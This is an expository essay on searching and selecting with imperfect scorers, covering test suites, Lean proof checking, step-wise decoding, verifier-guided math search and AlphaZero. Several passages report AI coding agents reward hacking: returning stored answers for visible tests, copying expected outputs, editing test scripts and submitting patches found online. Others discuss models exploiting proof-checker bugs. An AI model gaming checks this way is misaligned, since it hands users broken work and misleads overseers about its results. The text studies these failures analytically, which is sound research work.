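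### Agents that can see the tests

Independent resampling leaves f unchanged, but an agent that can run the tests and revise its program may raise f, because it can aim each revision at the tests the program just failed.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SpecBench* with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the difference in pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

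In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to build a compiler. It wrote a real one, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. That version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method ranked versions by how many visible tests they passed, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

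Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, although much of it looks like ordinary failure at a hard task. Both count the same in the false-pass calculation, since the user gets a program that doesn't work.

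More search did not reliably narrow the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Newer models have since overtaken the two used in the study, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so current gaps may well be smaller on tasks of the same size.

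An agent with access to the test files can also pass without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) puts the tests in the same folder as the agent's program, where the agent can copy the expected answers or edit the testing script. The benchmark withholds up to 30 percent of the test cases to catch this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that finds the official patch online and submits it. That spoils a measurement of the agent's ability, though a user who only wanted a working patch might not mind.

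Training can also raise f before selection. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reinforcement learning increased the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. At the higher rate, limiting the number of samples doesn't help much.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker comes much closer to eliminating false passes. Lean, which the largest AI mathematics projects use, is a programming language in which users can also state and prove theorems. Lean translates each proof into fully explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

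Very hard problems need a very strict checker, because the false-pass rate has to be small compared with c, the fraction of attempts that are correct. Suppose one attempt in a million produces a correct proof, and one in 10,000 produces a wrong proof that convinces a reviewer. Then 99 percent of the proofs the reviewer accepts are wrong. If only one attempt in a billion gets a wrong proof past a checker, that share falls to 0.1 percent. When the statement itself is false, c is zero, so every accepted proof exploits a flaw in the checker.

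Ramana Kumar demonstrated such a flaw in July 2026 with an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that, according to release notes from Lean (2026), let a proof establish any statement, even under the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the disproof exploited a different one in an older version of Nanoda.

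*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and that the mistake was in the program rather than the logic behind it. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which a user had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a bug of this kind in the previous version, Lean 3. Lean 3 may have been no safer, since few people had a reason to attack it.

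*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two specialists in formal methods on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an apparently significant result will pass the recommended check and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both expect more bugs and expect some AI models to exploit them. Max, who is betting that it will happen, argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, so training them against Lean will teach them to cheat Lean. Thomas replies that exploits need unusual code and tend to fail when someone inspects them in a different way. For example, Lean rejects the faulty definition behind the Collatz disproof when someone writes it out as ordinary source code.

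Thomas's argument is persuasive for important theorems, which experts will examine closely, but less so for a system that accepts thousands of minor proofs a day without anyone reading them. Running independent checkers helps in that case, because an exploit then has to get past all of them. Lean (2026) hosts a public collection of alternative kernels for this purpose.

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition. Lean accepts the proof and displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has no bug here, but a reader who didn't check the definitions would be misled. The same problem can be subtler in a long proof, where specialists may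 need time to understand the definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is the largest test so far of heavy search combined with a proof checker. The open question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel, proved in 88 hours that it can. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If each attempt at an idea took 100,000 tokens, that would be 1.3 million attempts, although these were not independent samples because the agents shared results. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes part would have cost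 about $6.5 million.

During those 88 hours, OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Its staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others. The staff also moved agents from other famous problems to this one after a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. All this selection relied on fallible judgments about what looked promising, not on Lean. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean code and checking it.

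The run therefore shows that a search can use imperfect scorers and still deliver a true result if the final check is sound. Choosing the problem that seemed to be going well doesn't weaken the proof, though it would have biased a statistical study. People also don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the result, because anyone can run the check on the published code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to the Lean check.

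Someone still had to compare the formal statement with the question. The theorem is about a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth outside force acting on it. That matches two of the four statements in the official prize problem, and proving either one settles the problem. The theorem doesn't answer whether a fluid with no outside force can do the same.

This selection was very strong, and it produced a result that a single sample would almost certainly never contain. It did not make the answer less correct, because premise 4 of the five-premise argument is false when a correct proof checker makes the final decision.

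### Goals that no checker can express

Formal checking is becoming practical for far more tasks. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses an old rule of thumb that formalizing one textbook page takes 40 hours, and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. By this estimate, formalizing the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken humans 132,800 hours, while the AI took 17. The post suggests using the same methods to verify that security policies are consistent or that an automated contract limits someone's liability. A commenter replies that the hard part will then be writing down the right requirement, although quick proofs also make it easier to try different versions.

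A proof about software also covers only the part that someone has formalized. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes tests of a file-compression program written and verified in Lean. The tests found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a flaw in an unverified part that reads archives. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger the memory error.

For the shop's sales emails, software could reliably check every discount code against a list of real ones. If one draft in 100 contains an invented code, rejecting those drafts removes the fault completely and otherwise barely changes the policy, since each remaining draft becomes only about 1.01 times as likely. The shop could then choose the best of 64 checked drafts without ever sending an invented code, however highly the sales scorer rated drafts that contained one.

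No comparable check exists for whether an email is misleading or a customer will regret the purchase. A draft can contain only real discounts and true sentences and still create a false impression. If the sales scorer gives such drafts higher scores, selection will make them more common, with or without the check. A sound checker catches the faults its formal rules describe, but whether other faults get through depends on the policy and the remaining scorers.

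The Navier–Stokes run also had a goal of this kind, since Lean can confirm the theorem but can't check whether the credit for it is fair. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used OpenAI's tools extensively. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

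## Search that selects at every step

Best-of-n compares complete outputs, but a program can also select while the model is still writing. For each sales email, it could draw four versions of the next sentence, keep the one that scores highest and continue from there. The assistant might almost never write the resulting email unaided, even though it proposed every sentence.

In the strict sense, a policy's support is every output with a nonzero probability. A language model gives every token a probability above zero at every point, so its support includes nearly every possible text. (Some programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which shrinks the support somewhat.) Staying inside the support offers no protection, because it includes emails that threaten the customer and emails that repeat one word 600 times.

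A policy's effective support is the narrower set of kinds of output that would turn up in a realistic number of samples. If the shop can generate at most a million drafts, a kind of email that occurs once in a trillion drafts is outside that set. Best-of-n rarely returns such an email, because the whole email must appear among the n drafts. Selection at every step only has to find a good next sentence among four candidates, many times in a row. Each chosen sentence is unremarkable given the text so far, but the complete sequence can be extremely rare.

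### How selection compounds

Let p(x | h) be the base policy's probability of continuing the text h with the step x. Let q(x | h) be the probability after a program picks the best of b continuations. The cap for best-of-n applies to each step, so q(x | h) is at most b times p(x | h). An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so after T steps its density ratio is at most

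b^T.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the KL contributions of the steps add up:

KL ≤ T × (log b − (b−1)/b).

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use this bound, which extends the single-round result of Beirami and colleagues.

Suppose the program writes a 600-token email in 50 steps of 12 tokens and draws four continuations at each step. The 200 short samples contain as much text as four complete emails. The table compares this with choosing among four complete emails and with a single round of best-of-n that has the same KL bound.

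| | Best of 4 emails | Best of 4 at each of 50 steps | Single round with equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated, in emails | 4 | 4 | 180 trillion |
| Largest possible density ratio | 4 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | 0.64 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Expected score (standard deviations above average) | 1.0 | 7.3 | 7.8 |

The last row assumes that an email's score is the sum of 50 independent bell-curve contributions, one per step, and that the program can see each contribution when it chooses. The best of four then averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean at each step. Over 50 steps these gains add up to 51.5, while the standard deviation of the total is √50, or about 7.1. The assistant alone would write an email with a score that high about once in six trillion attempts.

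Experiments have reached similar distances, at least by this bound. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), a program chose among 16-token continuations at each step. The upper bound on KL divergence was 2.9 nats with two continuations per step and 27.7 nats with 16. A single round of selection would need about three trillion complete replies to reach a bound of 27.7 nats.

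Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting among blocks of text could match the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Selecting by block also lets a product show the beginning of a reply before the model has finished the rest. They limited their comparisons to policies with a KL divergence of less than 10 nats from the original model, because policies further away show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

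### When the bound is loose

At many steps, few continuations are likely. After "Kind", an email almost always continues with "regards", so four draws will usually be identical. If every step had just two equally likely continuations, best-of-4 would contribute 0.46 nats per step instead of 0.64, and the density ratio could never exceed 2^50, about 10^15. Selection also has no effect at steps where the scorer rates all continuations equally.

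The cap of b^T is far too pessimistic for a fault that a single step can introduce. Suppose that, whatever the email says so far, the assistant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of inventing a discount in the next step. Selection can raise this to at most four in a million. Over 50 steps, the chance of an invented discount is then at most 200 in a million, or one in 5,000, whereas the b^T cap would allow selection to multiply the chance by 4^50.

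Compounding matters more for results that need many steps in the same direction, such as an email that puts slightly more pressure on the customer in every sentence. It can also undermine the assumption in the discount example. A search might build up an email about a spectacular one-day sale, and the assistant is much more likely to invent a discount there than in an ordinary email.

### Beam search and the empty translation

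The program described so far keeps one partial email. Beam search keeps several, extends each of them, and retains the best of the extended versions. A poor choice at one step does less damage because other partial emails remain. If the search keeps w partial emails and samples b continuations of each, the cap on the density ratio becomes w·b^T.

Translation software used beam search long before chatbots existed. It scored each text by the translation model's own probability for it, so the goal was to find the most probable translation. Researchers generally assumed that a more thorough search would produce better translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this by finding the most probable translation exactly. Adding a word can't raise a text's probability, so their program could safely discard any partial translation that was already less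 probable than a complete one it had found.

In a test on 2,169 English sentences, a standard English-to-German translation model rated an empty translation as the likeliest for 51.8 percent of them. Exact search, which always finds the likeliest translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. It missed the likeliest translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, which kept it from returning many of the empty ones.

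An empty translation can be the most likely output for the same reason that a repetitive essay can be more likely than any single natural one. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more likely than that sentence, although sampling would produce it only about once in 1,000 attempts. The problem gets worse with length, and for sentences over 40 tokens the most likely translation was almost always empty.

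Translation quality began to fall well before the search became exact. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows quality peaking at a beam size of ten, with larger beams producing translations that were too short. Dividing the score by the length fixed this, but exact search with the corrected score still did no better than ordinary beam search in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests. The model gave sensible samples, but its probabilities were a poor objective for a search to maximize.

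### Guidance from scorers of partial solutions

For math problems, developers usually guide the search with a separate verifier. One kind, a process reward model, scores partial solutions by predicting whether their steps are correct. Another, an outcome-supervised value model, estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Beam search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to keep. Tree search can use them too, and can also return to a branch it had set aside.

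*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares guided beam search with plain repeated sampling. It tests both methods with the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For each method, it counts the problems with at least one correct finished solution.

Guided search had a clear advantage when each method produced a single solution. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model was then more than 20 percentage points ahead, but it was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Search with the value model also fell behind, by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH.

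The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at three of MATH's five difficulty levels. Neither the model nor the verifier had trained on problems at the level in the last row.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
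| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, new to both | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search did worse even though it generated much more text, drawing eight continuations per partial solution at every step. The verifiers were the main cause. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures with the value model, the search had at some point produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, then discarded all of them. Drawing more continuations per step, which strengthens the selection, did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

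The comparison favors repeated sampling by counting a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is right, whereas a product would have to pick one. The verifiers were also small, and Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training data weakened the process reward model. A better verifier would probably move the crossover to a larger number of solutions. Choosing partial solutions at random, with a preference for high scores, kept a viable one more often, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

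### Why errors accumulate

Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain these failures mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They analyze a greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution at each step. A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. They model its score as its true value plus a limited bias and a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

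Suppose there are m viable candidates and k dead ends. Let Γ be the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any dead end before random error. For every cutoff λ, the chance that the search picks a dead end is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^m × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^k],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate has an error below λ. The bracket is the chance that at least one dead end has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to beat them all.

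With one viable candidate, 15 dead ends and an advantage of two standard deviations, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 20 percent on the failure rate. If the viable candidate has the same advantage over every dead end, the true rate is about 40 percent. The verifier would rank that candidate above any given dead end 92 percent of the time, but the search fails unless the candidate outranks all 15.

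The search must also succeed at every step. If each of ten steps has a failure rate of at least 20 percent, the search reaches a correct answer at most 11 percent of the time. The risk grows with each step because every step is another chance to lose the last viable solution. Later steps need not be riskier than earlier ones, since Joo and Klabjan assume that scores become more reliable as a solution nears its end. Drawing more continuations makes a viable one more likely to appear, but it also adds dead ends that might score well by chance. Keeping w partial solutions helps because w dead ends must then outscore all the viable candidates to eliminate them.

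The theorem depends on the difference between strict and effective support. Under strict support, almost every partial solution is viable, because the model could always write that it had made a mistake and start again. The theorem describes real searches only under effective support, where a "dead end" is a partial solution from which the model hardly ever recovers, so models that often correct themselves have fewer dead ends.

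Joo and Klabjan propose maximin search as a remedy, assuming that similar partial solutions have similar scoring errors. The search chooses the set with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for the worst error the set could share. The penalty is 2B for two identical solutions, where B is the assumed size of the errors, and √2·B, or about 1.41B, for two unrelated ones. The search therefore keeps an unrelated solution instead of a duplicate unless the duplicate scores at least about 0.59B higher.

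They tested the method with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four sets of math problems with two search sizes. Ordinary guided search did worse than best-of-n in nine of the 16 settings, better in five and equally well in two. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14. With the larger search on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the accuracies were:

| Generator | Best-of-n | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
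|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

These gains are modest. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 17 to 35 percent over guided search, comes largely from two competition exams with 30 problems each. On one of them, the score rose from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, which is about two more problems solved.

### Search that builds on earlier winners

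In the searches above, the model's task stays the same and only the partial text changes. Other searches, such as evolutionary search, change the task itself. In an evolutionary search, the program prompts the model for variations on the best solution so far, keeps the best variation and repeats. If it picks the best of b variations in each of R rounds, the cap of b^R still applies, but it is relative to a chain of revisions in which the program picks each winner at random. The cap doesn't limit how far the final version can be from anything the model would write in response to the original request.

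In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) studied groups of identical AI agents that had no assigned roles and posted their results and failures to a shared log as they worked. The agents were told to adopt another agent's approach only after it had produced a clearly better result, and to keep some variation of their own.

The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid games whose rules agents must work out by playing. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. Park and colleagues summarize this as k communicating agents matching 4k independent agents. Success rates were still low, at 8.0 percent for the team of five and 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily.

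Almost all the gain came from a few games. On one of them, none of 64 independent runs succeeded, but teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. The true success rate of a single run could still be as high as about 4.6 percent. Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21 percent of the time, so communication did more than add attempts.

The same study shows how a group can refine earlier winners. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. One agent found a 5,329-byte design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then improved different parts of it and combined the improvements, including some from a version that had fallen behind. The final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for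 the best human solution.

Three agents also built on each other's work to set a record on a problem of packing irregular pieces into a rectangle. The first proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow. The second rebuilt the idea from the description in the log and made it fast enough, and the third extended it to count contact with the walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone.

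Communication helped in these tasks because the agents could check whether a result was really better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback on unfinished work was less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Teams also did worse than single agents when each member had too small a budget to explore.

Even a fairly objective check can favor lucky results. The digit-recognition agents couldn't see the test images, but they learned whether each submission passed on them. An accuracy of 99.4 percent allows 60 mistakes on 10,000 images, and chance can easily change that number by eight. After many submissions near the threshold, the smallest submission that passes is likely to be slightly less accurate on new images than on the test images, because of the optimizer's curse.

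### Training on the winners

A developer can also make selection permanent by training the model to imitate the winners, then selecting from the new model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It relies on the fact that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round with n^M draws. This holds because the winner of n draws falls below quantile t with probability t^n, so the best of n such winners falls below t with probability t^(n²), and each further round multiplies the exponent by n again.

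Each round of best-of-2 doubles the equivalent number of samples and moves the policy roughly 0.7 nats further from its starting point. Ten rounds therefore match a single round of best-of-1,024, and 45 rounds would move the policy about 30 nats. Repeating these rounds follows the recipe Christiano saw in AlphaGo Zero, with best-of-2 as the step that improves the policy.

In a summarization experiment, training a model to match a fixed best-of-n target, with n set to 4, 8 or 16, soon stopped raising the reward. Repeated rounds with a small n kept raising it, and reached about the same reward as the fixed targets at a given KL divergence. Google trained its Gemma 1.1 models with a version based on best-of-2, which can include an extra penalty to slow the model's drift from its starting point.

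The identity is exact only if the model copies each round's distribution perfectly, including outputs that nobody sampled. An output that occurs once in a billion drafts will almost certainly be missing from the early rounds. Whether training makes it more common depends on how the model generalizes from the winners it was trained on. Iterated training can therefore make some rare outputs less common than best-of-n^M would, and others more common.

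### The 30-nat comparison

In the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI safety researchers debated whether selection is safer than training. One commenter, davidad, argued that filtering a model's outputs preserves useful correlations in its training data. For example, answers that look well reasoned tend to be more coherent. Reinforcement learning can break that connection by teaching the model to produce answers that look well reasoned but aren't.

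Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that selection could in principle find anything that reinforcement learning finds, because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. In practice, LawrenceC wrote, reinforcement learning finds sentences 30 nats or more from the base policy "all the time", but nobody will ever run best-of-n with e^30 (about 10 trillion) samples. LawrenceC added that best-of-n with that many samples would not be clearly safe either.

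The remark measures distance by how improbable a sentence is under the base policy, which is misleading for long texts. An ordinary 600-token email may have a probability of e^(−600) without any selection, because so many emails are possible. The comparison makes more sense in terms of KL divergence. It may also understate how far current training moves a model from its base policy, since developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models.

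LawrenceC was right about a single round of best-of-n, but selection at every step can move a policy this far with little compute. In the earlier example, 200 short samples moved the policy by up to 32 nats. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that someone trained the model.

Erik Jenner argued in the same discussion that training and selection can still differ at equal distances. Suppose two qualities, such as persuasiveness and truth, are positively correlated in a model's answers. The most persuasive of 1,000 answers will then tend to be unusually truthful as well. Training could instead make every answer more persuasive and leave truthfulness unchanged. Rohin Shah, by contrast, thought selection may suffer more from extremal Goodhart effects, because it can only pick more and more extreme samples, whereas training can change how the model produces good answers.

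Step-by-step selection keeps some of the advantage Jenner described, because every step still comes from the unchanged model. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.5 at each of the 50 steps, an email that scores 7.3 standard deviations above average is about 3.6 standard deviations above average in true value. But the correlation may not stay at 0.5. After 20 or 30 selected steps, the partial email may already be unlike anything in the scorer's training data, and the remaining choices then depend on scores that nobody has tested on such text.

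## Why search with learned evaluations works in Go and chess

Go and chess programs seem to be a counterexample to the worry about selecting with a flawed scorer. AlphaGo Zero has a value network, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a position, and it searches extensively for moves that lead to highly rated positions. The estimates contain errors, as a reward model's do, yet the program plays far better with the search than without it.

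### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaGo Zero's neural network has two outputs. One is a policy, which gives each legal move a probability. The other is a value estimate, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that the program repeats 1,600 times for each move during training:

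1. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. It adds that position to the tree and records the policy's probability for each legal move there.
3. The network estimates the new position's value. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. The program passes the value back up the path, reversing its sign at alternate levels because one player's gain is the other's loss. Each move's value is the average of all the evaluations below it.

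On the way down the tree, the program always follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the policy's probability for it (its prior), n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search starts with moves the policy favors and gradually concentrates on those with good average values.

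In competitive play, the program then makes the move it has visited most often. This is more cautious than choosing the move with the highest average, because a move visited only twice could have a high average by luck. A move becomes the most visited only if its average stays high as the search keeps returning to it.

### How much search adds

Silver and colleagues rated several Go programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, although nobody could test this directly.

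AlphaZero is a later version that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

Elo ratings only compare programs with one another, so they could hide errors that all the programs share. Chess endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used these endgames to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The table shows its total mistakes in six four-piece endgames, which together have about 20.6 million positions. A mistake is a move that turns a win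 into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes with a weak network | Mistakes with a strong network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy only) | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

Search removed 96 percent of the weak network's mistakes and 99.8 percent of the strong one's. Unlike the gold scores in the reward-model experiments, true value kept improving across the whole range. But network quality mattered even more than search, since the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak one with 1,600 simulations.

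### Exact rules and real results

One explanation is that the program has the exact rules of the game, so every position in its search tree could arise in play. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

Search clearly helps near the end of a game. Haque found that 400 simulations routinely solved positions where the result was only a few moves away, even ones the policy handled badly. The remaining mistakes were in positions where the result was further off.

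Reaching true game results during the search can't directly explain good play in the opening, where nearly every simulation stops at a network estimate long before the game ends. The search may not need exact rules either. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, plans with a learned model of the game (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*) and still plays at a superhuman level. But MuZero trains on the results of real games, which suggests that true results matter most during training.

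### Training on the program's own games

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and to match how often the search visited each move. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the search steers games towards such positions, the program loses many of those games, and the next version of the network rates the positions lower. The first training run included 4.9 million games in about three days, each with a true result.

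Best-of-n with a fixed reward model has no such feedback. If the reward model overrates a misleading email, the shop sends it, and the reward model will overrate the next one just as much.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against the optimizer's curse. To avoid selecting on noise, a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games. A new network that was no better would pass this test only about 2 percent of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and continually updated a single network, so the safeguard was evidently not essential.

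A comparison with human data suggests that training on the program's own games matters. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from correcting errors, because self-play also let the program discover moves that people rarely play.

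Trudeau and Bowling argue that search improves play only if the values are accurate for the positions in its tree. AlphaZero trains on the positions it actually plays, which are a small part of that tree. Trudeau and Bowling therefore started many practice games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. The program then learned faster in Connect Four and in Go on a small board. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), saved game positions and saved search positions gave similar results, so wider coverage seems to help even when the training positions don't come from the search tree.

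### Averaging instead of taking the maximum

Traditional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the best available move. The value of the current position therefore comes from the evaluation of a single position at the end of the expected line of play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that when a neural network evaluates positions, minimax carries the network's largest errors back to the current position, whereas AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out.

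Suppose a program is choosing among 30 equally good moves, and its evaluation of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest-rated move is then overrated by about 0.4 on average. If the program averages 100 independent evaluations of each move, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and the highest-rated move is overrated by about 0.04.

The real gain is smaller because errors in the same part of the tree are correlated. Positions that follow the same move share most of their pieces, so a network that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others in the same way. Extra evaluations then add little, as with ensembles of reward models. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 evaluations reduces the error only about as much as averaging four independent ones. That halves the error, but the best of the 30 moves is still overrated by about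 0.2, and even a million evaluations would barely reduce this further.

Averaging also can't be the whole explanation. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than minimax programs. Stockfish has since added a neural network to its minimax search and remains one of the strongest chess programs, so a learned evaluator can work well without averaging.

### Replies that refute overrated moves

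When the network overrates a move, the search examines the opponent's replies, favoring those that are best for the opponent. If a strong reply leads to positions that the network evaluates correctly, the move's average evaluation falls and the search shifts to other moves. The search can therefore correct the network's error about a position as long as the network is right about the positions a few moves later.

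In one of Haque's endgames, Leela's network gave a drawing move a value of 0.283 and a winning move 0.271. A search with 400 simulations chose the drawing move. With 800 simulations, it examined more of the positions that followed, where the evaluations were more accurate, and chose the winning move.

The opponent is useful here but probably not essential. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that methods similar to those first developed for two-player games also work well in video games, robotics and industrial control. Even without an opponent, a program can discover that a plan is bad by following its consequences.

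### A prior that limits what the search tries

The policy's prior keeps the search from spending much time on strange moves. Suppose c is 1, the best move found so far has an average value of 0.1, and the policy gave that move a probability of one half. An untried move starts with an average value of zero, so its total is P·√N. After 1,600 simulations, √N is 40, and the search has tried only moves with a prior above about 0.3 percent. By comparison, best-of-1,600 has an 80 percent chance of drawing a move with a probability of one in 1,000, and will select it if the scorer overrates it enough.

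This protection is weaker when the program is losing. If every move tried so far has a negative average value, an untried move with a value of zero looks better, and the search tries it sooner.

The original AlphaGo played much worse without its policy network. One forum reader asked whether this meant that choosing the move with the best predicted result could never work in an adversarial game. Others replied that the policy network mainly saves time by focusing the search on a few of up to 361 legal moves. One guessed that a program without the policy network would do better if it had about 40 times as much computing power, and another doubted it. Nobody in the discussion tested this, so it remains unclear how much the policy network protects against overrated moves and how much it just makes the search more efficient.

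### Where deeper search plays worse

More search does not always help. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau described artificial games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. Researchers call this effect game-tree pathology.

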